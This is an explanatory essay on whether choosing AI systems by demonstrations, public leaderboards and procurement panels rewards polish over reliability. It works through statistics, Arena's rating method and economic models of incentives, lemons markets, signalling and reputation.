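# Choosing AI systems by demonstrations and leaderboards: does it reward polish over reliability?

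## How AI systems are chosen, and what a demonstration can show

People who choose an AI system usually see little of its work before committing to it. They try a chatbot for a few minutes, look up a public ranking, or watch vendors present to a panel. Their choice rests largely on a demonstration, a short sample of the system's work on tasks that the seller chose or that happened to come up. Researchers and officials disagree about whether choosing this way favours systems that impress over those that work dependably. The disagreement matters in practice because purchases of AI are growing fast. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

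Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two vendors' AI assistants to answer applicants' questions. A panel of officials watches both answer the same ten prepared questions, then must pick one to handle 100,000 ordinary cases.

### What ten answers can show

A correct answer in front of the panel shows that the assistant can answer that question at least once. This is useful for weeding out products that cannot do the job at all. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, meaning how often a system does its task correctly over repeated, ordinary use, including hard and unexpected cases.

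Even if the ten questions were a random draw from the agency's ordinary cases, an assistant that gets one case in ten wrong would still answer all ten correctly 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score would be compatible with any failure rate up to about 26%, or 26,000 wrong answers in 100,000.

Comparing two vendors is no easier. If one assistant fails on 2% of cases and its rival on 10%, the agency is choosing between 2,000 errors and 10,000 in every 100,000 cases. Over ten questions, the better assistant scores higher 58% of the time and the worse one 7% of the time. They tie the remaining 35% of the time, and the panel has to decide on some other basis. Polish is then likely to count, including formatting, length, fluency, confidence and anything else that makes work look good at first sight, whether or not it is right.

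Failures tend to cluster in particular kinds of case, so a demonstration with prepared questions, which are not chosen at random, can give a buyer no sign of them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. On tasks labelled "stop", results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not vary between attempts. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on about one task in nine.

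There is also the matter of whether anyone notices a failure. The panel has the right answers to its ten questions in front of it. The caseworker who later reads answer number 40,000 does not. People miss errors even when they have a correct answer alongside for comparison. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined mathematics questions on a public voting site and found that when one of two answers was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74% of the time. (Two AI models did the marking, and the figure covers only questions on which they agreed.)

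### Why AI is harder to judge than most products

A demonstration is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a kettle, because the AI system may give a different answer to the same question an hour later. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and many had trouble when the same request was reworded. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose.

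The gap between how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time grows quickly with repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 70% of them will succeed at least once in three tries 97% of the time, but on all three only 34% of the time. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) uses these figures to warn against scoring agents by their best attempt. The figures follow from arithmetic, so they illustrate the problem without measuring its size.

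How much output varies between runs depends heavily on the task. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the main themes in 1,000 customer comments, and repeated the request ten times without changing anything. Between any two runs, roughly three-quarters of the themes had no match. That share fell to about a tenth when an agent built on the same model worked from a stored list of themes, so the product's design matters as well as the model. Output varied less on exam-style questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, but it also notes that a model can be consistently wrong.

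Wrong answers from a language model look much like right ones, whereas older software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error message. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, a case Rabanser and colleagues list among failures of systems that had looked capable in internal assessments. A buyer also cannot rely on a system's stated confidence. On one of the two sets of tasks in the Rabanser study, the newest models were no better than older ones at distinguishing their correct answers from their mistakes, and some were worse.

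The remaining option is to check the answers, which may cost more than producing them. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to verify one reply, verifying 100,000 takes about 16,700 hours, or around ten years of full-time work for one person. The computer time to write the replies would cost a small fraction of the wages for that work. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verification, was the most common concern about AI.

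Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat, before paying, but has to use an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, to find out how good it is. Phillip Nelson set out this distinction in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973, whose quality the buyer may never know for certain. The standard example is a car repair, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) discuss at length in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. The customer can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

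An AI assistant has qualities of all three kinds. Its tone, layout and speed are search qualities, which a demonstration displays well. Its steadiness over a month of real work is an experience quality. The correctness of an answer that nobody checks is a credence quality. For example, an applicant who is wrongly told that she does not qualify, and so never applies, may not learn of the mistake. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that markets for credence goods can still work honestly under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what they received or that a liability rule protects them. The agency can write liability into its contract, but it would still have to find the wrong answers before it could claim for them.

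### Three settings

Evaluators, the people or AI models that judge systems to choose among them, work under quite different conditions depending on where they make the choice.

In the open market, individuals and firms pick a product for their own use, usually after trying it out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people, and 82% reported "vibe-testing", or judging a model by giving it their own prompts or tasks. Professionals often start the same way. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), twelve practitioners described beginning their evaluation of AI products with informal "vibe checks", and only three could explain their process at all clearly. Such a trial may take minutes or days. A person who buys for herself bears most of the consequences of a bad choice and can usually cancel, while an employer who buys for a thousand staff is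 less directly affected.

The evaluator on a public leaderboard is often an anonymous volunteer who spends only as long as it takes to read two answers. A careless vote has no consequences for the voter, but it can mislead people who rely on the ranking and may have little else to go on. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how the city selects language models. Even technical staff struggled to relate scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to their own use of a model. They also admitted that raw scores would incline them to choose the top-scoring model, even where a lower-ranked one might do the job as well and suit the city's other aims better.

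In formal procurement, an agency publishes its requirements, vendors bid, and a panel of officials chooses among the bids by scoring them against set criteria. For a long time, panels scored mainly written proposals. Kelman (2019) recalls in *'Show, don't tell' takes hold in federal contracting* that critics derided this as an "essay-writing contest". Agencies adopted demonstrations partly to address this problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Tips for Conducting Better Technical Demonstrations* (2020) describes vendors performing a sample task, either live or off-site by a deadline, often in place of the written technical volume. Under the State of Montana's *RFP Roles Responsibilites*, each committee member scores every presentation independently and may do so immediately afterward.

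A few hours of demonstrations can decide a contract that runs for years, and the people who live with the result are mostly staff and members of the public who did not attend. The US Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing rules for federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asks agencies to seek, where practicable, demonstrations and tests in conditions close to those of real operation. But the Government Accountability Office found that in some purchases the vendor had brought the product to the agency before the agency had stated any specific need for AI, which leaves officials with no standard of their own for judging a demonstration. None of the four agencies whose purchases it examined in depth was systematically collecting lessons learned, so one panel may not learn from another's mistakes.

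### How an arena turns votes into ratings

The dispute centres on leaderboards called arenas, websites where people compare answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote on which is better. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative AI systems.

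A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both bad". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model's rating appears. The site may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes so that the extra exposure does not bias the scores. Developers can also test unreleased versions privately, which Singh and colleagues say distorts the ranking.

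The votes become ratings through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one number per AI model. On the scale that arenas commonly use, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R stands for a model's rating. Equal ratings give a probability of one half. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), about 91%: ten wins for each loss, or odds of ten to one. A lead of 20 points gives only 53%. The computer searches for the set of ratings under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. A simple average of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents, and the Bradley-Terry calculation corrects for this.

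Odds of ten to one refer to votes and do not mean that A makes a tenth of B's errors, because a rating does not count errors. Some votes carry hardly any information about quality. In the 135,634 judgments that Jung and colleagues analysed, over 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still declared a winner in 79% of them. An overall rating also depends on who votes. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Three of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis, though no Claude model made the overall top 20, so the overall table alone would have been a poor guide for an agency with many records to process. Arenas can adjust ratings for length and formatting, a correction called style control, but that does not change whose questions the votes reflect.

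### Selection effects and incentive effects

Suppose the benefits agency picks the assistant with the better-looking answers, and it turns out to fail more often than its rival. The harm comes entirely from how the panel chose. This is a selection effect, meaning that the signal evaluators use changes which system they choose but not the systems themselves. Now suppose both vendors learn how the panel decided and, before the next tender, move engineers from fixing unusual cases to preparing the assistants for likely questions. This is an incentive effect, meaning that developers change what they build because they know which signal evaluators use.

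If fluent answers generally come from more capable systems, a panel that picks by fluency will do better than one that picks at random. Picking by fluency could still draw effort away from reliability once vendors notice it. The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Government buyers met a crude version of this problem in the late 1980s. By Kelman's account, agencies sometimes required bidders to bring in their equipment and prove that it worked, and bidders often arrived with systems "carefully tuned to work at least once".

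Much of the argument over demonstrations confuses their effect on which systems buyers choose with their effect on how developers build them. If highly ranked systems are also the more accurate ones, that is evidence about selection, but it doesn't show what developers gave up to climb the ranking. Evidence that developers tune their systems for a ranking shows that it affects their incentives. It does not establish that buyers end up worse off than they would under another method, because a demonstration may be a poor guide to reliability and still be a better one than a written proposal.

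Critics say that choosing by demonstration rewards appearance, because developers who can improve either what evaluators see or what they do not see will favour the visible part. This argument is most precise in formal models of effort. Defenders reply that a demonstration is inexpensive evidence that a weak system often cannot fake, and that buyers who choose badly find out, complain and switch. The two sides disagree on several questions that evidence can address. These are whether evaluators prefer a well-presented answer even when it is worse, whether training a system to win votes makes it less or more reliable, how soon buyers discover failures and whether they can still switch by then, and whether a longer test on the buyer's own work would cost less than the errors it prevents.

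## The case that choosing by demonstration favours appearance

Picking the vendor with the best demonstration usually helps a buyer, even when demonstrations are a poor guide to reliability, as long as vendors do nothing in response.

### What a weak signal costs

Suppose the benefits agency has ten vendors instead of two and picks the one whose demonstration scores highest. How much more reliable than the average vendor will the winner be? That depends on the correlation between demonstration scores and reliability, written ρ (rho). At a correlation of 1 the scores track reliability exactly, and at 0 they have nothing to do with it. If scores and reliability both follow a bell curve across vendors, then

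$$\text{expected gain in reliability} = \rho \times m_n$$

where the gain is in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and m_n is the average highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws m_n is about 1.54, so the winning demonstration will typically lie 1.54 standard deviations above the average one. Each standard deviation of lead in the demonstration goes with ρ standard deviations of lead in reliability. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 1.08 if ρ is 0.7, and 0.46 if ρ is 0.3.

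| Vendors to choose from | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.7 | Gain at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.54 |

Suppose the vendors' error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An agency that chose a vendor at random could expect 10,000 wrong answers in 100,000 cases. Choosing the best of ten demonstrations would reduce that to about 8,600 at ρ = 0.3 and 6,800 at ρ = 0.7, and a perfect signal would reduce it to 5,400. At ρ = 0.3, the agency loses most of the benefit of having ten vendors to choose from, but it still does better than choosing at random. It would do better still with only three vendors and ρ = 0.7.

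When demonstrations are a weak signal of quality, the winning vendor is also likely to disappoint. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that generate several candidate changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, uses a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much of a winner's lead is real and how much is luck. If a demonstration score is true quality plus unrelated noise, the real share is ρ squared, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. About half of the winner's lead over the average vendor is real at ρ = 0.7, but only 9% is at ρ = 0.3. An agency that treats the whole lead as real may overpay or skip checks it would otherwise have made, though it can protect itself by expecting less than the score suggests.

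All this assumes fairly well-behaved noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if the noise is independent and normally distributed, true quality should keep rising with the imperfect score. In the paper's experiments with language models, it did not always do so, so one of the assumptions had failed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) looks only at the top scorers, such as the best 1%. For some plausible distributions, a measure that tracks quality well across the whole field has zero or even negative correlation with quality in that group. The same could be true for buyers who compare only the leaders on a ranking.

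### How reward for visible work draws effort from hidden work

The case for harm rests mainly on the incentive effect, and the standard formal version of that argument is about employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills that the tests covered. Some teachers also cheated, including one in South Carolina whose school caught them giving pupils the answers in 1989.

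In their home-building example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure attention to detail. The builder has a single pool of attention to divide between the two and will do some work without any bonus. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder will spend every hour on speed, because only those hours earn extra money. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee.

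Effort on detail falls all the way to zero only because the two tasks compete so directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general rule. Leaving out errors of measurement, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best reward is 0.5 when the tasks compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and 1.5 when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5). The same reward can therefore be too strong or too weak, depending on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier.

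Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies were most likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus.

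For an AI vendor, the visible task is whatever shows in a demonstration, and the hidden one is dependable work on unusual cases. Suppose a vendor has 100 weeks of engineering time to split between them. Each task has diminishing returns, so that the vendor achieves a percentage of the possible result equal to ten times the square root of the weeks it spends. If sales depend equally on both results, the vendor does best to spend 50 weeks on each, achieving 71% on both.

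Suppose buyers give the demonstration twice as much weight. The vendor should then shift weeks from unusual cases to the demonstration until an extra week on either would add the same amount to sales, which happens at 80 weeks on the demonstration and 20 on unusual cases. The demonstration result rises to 89%, but the share of unusual cases the assistant handles correctly falls from 71% to 45%. If a rival makes the same change, neither vendor gains customers, both sell a worse product, and either would risk losing customers by changing back alone.

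The flat fee that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest doesn't work as well here, because a vendor earns nothing until it wins the customer. Many engineers no doubt do careful work without a bonus, as the builder does, but their employer decides how much time they get for it.

Some recent papers apply this kind of model to AI. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark's designer chooses how much each test item counts, and an AI company then decides where to put its effort. A table of numbers, M, records how far the same improvement work raises two items together. If the score rewards only item 1, item 2 also improves when the entry linking them is positive, but gets worse when it is negative.

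Haupt and colleagues did not estimate the whole table, but they used a family of small models to estimate the cheapest way to improve performance on each of several thousand test questions. For about half of the questions it was fine-tuning on example answers, for a third it was reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts), and for only 14% it was more of the initial training on large amounts of text. A plain average over the questions would therefore tend to steer companies towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. These estimates don't measure polish against reliability, but they suggest that the way a test adds up its scores affects what companies spend money on.

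A shared ranking may also make products more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how developers divide their investment among capabilities in response to a common evaluation. It discusses a related result by Donahue and Raghavan that ranking producers by their plain win rate can encourage them all to make similar things, while some weighted versions encourage specialisation. That would matter to the benefits agency if few voters asked about the kinds of unusual cases it handles.

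### Why a reliable vendor may not be able to charge more

A vendor that spent its 50 weeks on unusual cases may not succeed by charging a higher price. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why, using the example of used cars. Owners know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so with full information every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. If buyers can't tell the cars apart and the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1. Lowering the price makes the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, so the average car is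 always worth less to buyers than its price, and no cars are sold.

The market for AI has not vanished, so a milder version fits it better. Suppose a reliable assistant costs $100,000 a year to supply and is worth $150,000 a year to an agency, while an unreliable one costs $40,000 and is worth $60,000. Buyers can't tell them apart but know how common each is. If two-thirds of vendors are reliable, an agency will pay up to $120,000, and reliable vendors can stay in business. If only a third are, it will pay at most $90,000, which is less than reliable vendors' costs, so they leave.

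Even in the better case, a reliable vendor makes $20,000 and could make $80,000 by quietly switching to the cheaper product. Akerlof's general point is that when buyers judge by a statistic for the whole market, the return on good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provided it. The buyers in this example know they might get a bad assistant, so they lower their offers, and those lower offers push the good vendors out even though no buyer has been fooled.

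Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know more than buyers. He shows that trade goes ahead if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. AI vendors probably know more than their customers about where their systems fail, but they may not know much, since systems that pass internal assessments still fail in use. A vendor that knew no more than its customers would have no reason to withdraw from the market and little reason to spend money finding out where its system fails.

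### Why a score may get worse as it matters more

Demonstrations may be informative only until people rely on them. That would be a more awkward problem than if they were uninformative from the start, since buyers might then learn to ignore them. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a borrower who can raise her credit score by spreading the same spending across several cards, without becoming any less likely to default.

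If every borrower did this equally well, all the scores would rise together and their order would still mean something. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, deal with the case in which people differ in how well they can game a score. As the stakes rise, they show, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done without the incentive. A simple form of the model, which the same authors use in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), is

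$$x = \eta + s\gamma$$

Here x is the score that the buyer sees, η (eta) is the score that the vendor would have earned without special effort, and γ (gamma) is the vendor's gaming ability. The stakes, s, combine how heavily buyers rely on the score and how easily vendors can change it. Let η stand for reliability. If vendors vary as much in gaming ability as in reliability, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and reliability is

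$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With no stakes, ρ is 1. It falls to 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3. By the earlier formula, the gain from choosing the best of ten falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09 and then to 0.49, although the ranking looks just as orderly.

Frankel and Kartik add that showing scores to more observers can make the scores less informative to those already using them. This fits public leaderboards fairly well. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's rank correlates with its commercial adoption, so vendors gain more from a high rank than they would if only researchers looked at it. An agency that starts choosing by the leaderboard adds slightly to that incentive and makes the ranking slightly less useful to every other agency.

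In the model, choosing by score can also be worse than choosing at random. Suppose vendors who are better at gaming tend to be less reliable, with a correlation of −0.5. At s = 3, the correlation between score and reliability is then −0.19, and the best-scoring vendor of ten is on average 0.29 standard deviations *less* reliable than one picked at random. The multitask model gives a reason to expect a negative correlation, because time spent preparing demonstrations is not spent on unusual cases. But a company with more money and better engineers could easily be both better at gaming and more reliable. If the correlation between gaming and reliability is +0.5, ρ is 0.69 even at s = 3, and demonstrations remain a decent guide. Theory alone is not enough to establish which case describes the AI market.

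### What has to be true for the harm to occur

Each of these arguments depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI, and they do not all fail for the same reason.

Work on demonstrations may also improve reliability. A vendor that fixes a mistake because it would look bad in front of a panel also fixes it for every applicant. For the 100-week vendor, the effect of moving weeks to demonstration work depends on how much reliability each of those weeks adds. If it adds as much as a week of direct work on unusual cases, the buyer loses no reliability. If it adds half as much, each week moved loses the reliability that half a week of direct work would have added. Success in demonstrations may also pay for more engineers, but at a split of 80 to 20 the vendor would need 250 weeks in total to give unusual cases their original 50. The most direct evidence concerns whether systems make more or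 fewer mistakes after developers train them to win votes.

Buyers may also discount polish. If buyers in the 100-week example went back to equal weights, the vendor would again split its time evenly. But buyers would need some evidence of reliability to reward, because a vendor has little reason to do either kind of work if they ignore polish and reward nothing else. Discounting also helps with muddled scores. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, a buyer who takes scores at face value judges quality no more accurately than one who ignores them, while a buyer who discounts them sensibly cuts the average squared error by about two-thirds.

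Frankel and Kartik find that a buyer large enough to influence sellers should go further and commit to relying on the score less than seems justified once the scores are in. This gives sellers less reason to game it. A single agency among many buyers would gain little from this, because it would be ignoring useful information while vendors kept preparing for everyone else. A central purchasing office might have enough influence for it to work. The advice can also reverse if the buyer values the extra effort for its own sake. Some polish is worth valuing this way, since an applicant is better off with a clear letter than with a muddled one that is equally correct.

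Discounting doesn't solve the lemons problem, however, because Akerlof's buyers already discount. A market is protected from that problem when buyers discover hidden quality while it can still affect the vendor's income. The vendor in our example could make $80,000 a year from the unreliable assistant or $20,000 a year from the reliable one. If agencies discover the difference after a year and leave for good, the unreliable assistant earns $80,000 in total, which the reliable one matches if its customers stay for four years. If the agency has instead signed a binding five-year contract, the unreliable assistant earns $400,000 before the agency can act on what it has learned, and the reliable one would need to keep its customer for twenty years to earn as much.

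## The case that demonstrations inform buyers and markets correct errors

Defenders of choosing by demonstration argue that some polish is worth paying for, and that a vendor that wins on polish alone will lose its customers once they start using the product. They can argue this and still accept that ten good answers reveal little about the next 100,000, and that vendors prepare for demonstrations. They add that government officials who don't watch a demonstration often have only a written bid to go on.

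### Presentation as part of quality

An accurate letter about benefits doesn't help an applicant who finds it too dense to finish. On this view, clarity matters to users, so critics are wrong to treat a leaderboard voter's preference for the clearer of two answers as a bias.

Sometimes an agency buys a system mainly for its interface. 18F's *What we learned from building a pool of agile vendors* (2018) describes one such purchase. 18F, a team of technologists inside the US General Services Administration, worked with a vendor on a new interface for the system that manages background checks on federal employees. The system's purpose stayed the same, but the new version was meant to make a long, complex form easier to complete and to improve the data by checking what applicants entered.

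Competition may also push sellers towards polish that helps customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that firms spending money on their image will favour things that customers also find useful. They suggest this may be why shops selling high-quality goods often have amenities such as fitted carpets. By the same reasoning, an AI company should prefer a clear summary to decorative formatting if users get more from it. But Klein and Leffler also expect some showy spending that has no direct use, because buyers who are unsure what quality costs may take it as a good sign.

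Clear writing also makes wrong answers easier to understand and act on. Say the agency's first assistant is right 90% of the time and 95% of applicants understand its letters, while its rival is right 95% of the time but only 80% understand. Out of 1,000 applicants, the first assistant gives 855 a correct answer they understand, and the rival 760. The first also gives 95 people a wrong answer they understand, against 40 for the rival. The first is the better choice only if acting on a wrong answer does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. That is probably true for questions about opening hours but may well be false for questions about eligibility.

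Clarity is much easier to judge than correctness, so voters and panels are likely to give clarity more weight than someone who could see both would. Arena votes can help measure the difference.

### What a costly demonstration can reveal

Phillip Nelson, who distinguished search goods from experience goods, also argued that advertising can inform buyers even when it contains no facts about the product. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) formalised this idea in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, using a model in which repeat purchases are crucial. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) explain in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* that better producers get more repeat sales, so a first-time customer is worth more to them.

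The same logic applies to demonstrations. Suppose a first sale earns any seller 1. Repeat purchases from satisfied customers earn a good seller another 9, while a bad seller's customers never return. Buyers will buy only from sellers who give a demonstration.

| | Good seller | Bad seller |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat sales | 9 | 0 |
| Profit if the demonstration costs 3 | 7 | −2 |
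| Profit if it costs 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If a demonstration costs 3, only the good seller pays for one, so buyers can infer quality from the payment itself, even if they learn nothing from watching. If it costs 0.5, both sellers pay, and buyers can't use the payment to tell them apart. The signal works at any cost between 1 and 10, since above 10 not even the good seller can recover the money.

A low introductory price can signal quality just as advertising can, because the seller also gives up money now in the hope of repeat sales. In the full model, a seller whose good product costs no more to make than a bad one does better to signal with a low price than with advertising. Free trials of AI products are an example, and perhaps so are the discounts AI companies have offered the US government.

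Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, is more suspicious. Under the heading that there is no such thing as a free lunch, she compares the Trump administration's agreements for AI tools at "government-friendly pricing" with Microsoft's offer of a "free" security upgrade to government customers in the early 2020s. In the example above, this amounts to doubting that a bad seller gets no repeat sales. If customers find it so hard to leave that a bad seller still earns 6 from them, it makes 7 in total and can afford a demonstration costing 3. The generous offer is then better evidence of how hard it is to leave than of quality.

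A bad seller may also earn more than a good one from the first sale. In the earlier example, the unreliable vendor earned $80,000 a year and the reliable one $20,000. If either were certain to win a one-year contract by giving a demonstration, the demonstration would have to cost more than $80,000 to deter the unreliable vendor, and the reliable vendor would need more than four years to earn that back. Research on ordinary advertising offers only modest support for the theory. It generally finds a weak correlation between how much firms advertise and product quality, though the correlation is stronger for established products.

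AI makes the cost condition harder to meet. A vendor of AI software has already built the product it is showing, and AI tools can produce the tailored slides, sample data and mock-ups that used to take staff weeks to make. When an impressive presentation costs almost nothing, giving one no longer distinguishes a good seller from a bad one.

A cheap demonstration can still inform buyers if it is harder for a bad vendor to give. If the panel brings its own questions on the day, a good vendor's assistant might answer them at a cost of 0.5, while a bad vendor would have to spend 2 on specialists to supply the answers behind the scenes. The bad vendor would lose 1 by taking part, so it stays away. The information comes from the difficulty of the task, which the panel controls unless it accepts the vendor's own questions.

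### What a vendor loses by disappointing its customers

Klein and Leffler asked when vendors can't get away with the poor work that critics of demonstrations worry about. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty, but that buyers tell one another everything at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them at the next purchase, and it cannot come back under a new name.

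Even this is not enough if competition has driven prices down to cost, because an honest firm then makes no profit on future sales and has nothing to lose if they disappear. Reputation keeps a firm honest only if the price includes a premium above cost and that premium, over all future sales, is worth more than the firm could gain by cheating now.

For a vendor with one customer, a simple version of this condition is

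$$p \geq g\,\left[(1+r)^T - 1\right]$$

Here p is the yearly premium over the cost of reliable service, and g is what the vendor saves each year if it supplies an unreliable product. T is the number of years before the customer can leave, and r is the interest rate. A vendor that cheats saves g a year until the contract ends and loses p every year after that.

In the earlier example, a reliable assistant cost $100,000 a year to supply and an unreliable one cost $40,000, so g is $60,000. At an interest rate of 10%, the lowest price that keeps the vendor honest depends heavily on the contract's length.

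| Time before the customer can leave | Premium needed per year | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $480 | $100,480 |
| 1 year | $6,000 | $106,000 |
| 5 years | $36,600 | $136,600 |
| 10 years | $95,600 | $195,600 |

The reliable assistant was worth $150,000 a year to the agency. The longest contract that can support honest service is therefore a little over six years, so a five-year contract can work if the agency is willing to pay for it, but a ten-year contract cannot. A monthly subscriber is in a far stronger position, provided she notices the errors.

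By this calculation, public contracts are often long or large enough to make cheating worthwhile for vendors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports that some AI contracts signed by US states run for a decade or more. The median value in a set of more than 600 state contracts was about $1 million. States also use cooperative agreements, in which one state runs a competition and others adopt its contract without repeating the process. If the first state chose badly, the same terms can lock many others into that choice.

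Switching vendors costs money even where the contract allows it. An agency that would have to spend $100,000 on moving its records and retraining its staff will stay with a disappointing vendor unless a better one would save it more than that. The vendor can work this out too, so it has little reason to fix problems that cost the agency less than the switch would.

One-off purchases are worse still. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows which sale will be the last, no premium can protect it, because there are "no future sales to lose". Buyers will then pay only for minimum quality in the last sale, which makes the sale before it the last one that matters, and so on back to the first. A premium can still work if it is uncertain when the firm will stop trading. But a start-up that expects to close or sell itself within two years may be near the last-sale case, and its customers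 may not know it.

Markets can correct errors only if buyers discover that a system is unreliable, which they may not, and then record and share what they learn. The agencies that the Government Accountability Office studied closely were not systematically collecting what they learned.

Despite these limits, demonstrations can work together with reputation, which gives their defenders a good argument. Klein and Leffler note that cheating is less of a problem when buyers can detect more of a product's quality before they pay. If a demonstration exposes any assistant that costs less than $70,000 a year to supply, a vendor can save only $30,000 a year by cheating. The premium needed then falls from $36,600 to $18,300 for a five-year contract, and to $47,800 for a ten-year contract, which the agency could just afford. Even a demonstration that only screens out the worst products may therefore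 make the remaining vendors easier to trust.

The theory also implies that a very low price is a bad sign, since a vendor that earns no premium has nothing to protect. Agencies that pick the cheapest of several apparently equal bids remove the vendor's reason to stay honest. Some agencies have moved away from this practice, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes one US method in which officials choose the bidder with the highest technical rating and check only that its price is fair and reasonable. This method allows a premium, but the premium may go to the wrong vendor if the technical rating is based on a polished demonstration.

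### Demonstrations compared with written bids

In formal procurement, the case for demonstrations depends less on economic theory than on the fact that officials would otherwise have to rely on written bids. A demonstration at least requires the vendor to have something that runs, while a written bid describes what the vendor intends to do and may be the work of a specialist bid writer.

18F tried this on a fairly large scale in 2015, when it used a blanket purchase agreement to set up a pool of software firms that agencies could hire quickly. According to 18F's *Announcing the agile BPA awards* (2015), firms had to submit a working prototype based on a public dataset and show their work in a public code repository. The dataset came from the Food and Drug Administration. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that many of the competing firms thought the method would be effective.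 Federal News Network counted 16 winners, six large and ten small, though 18F later gave the total as 17.

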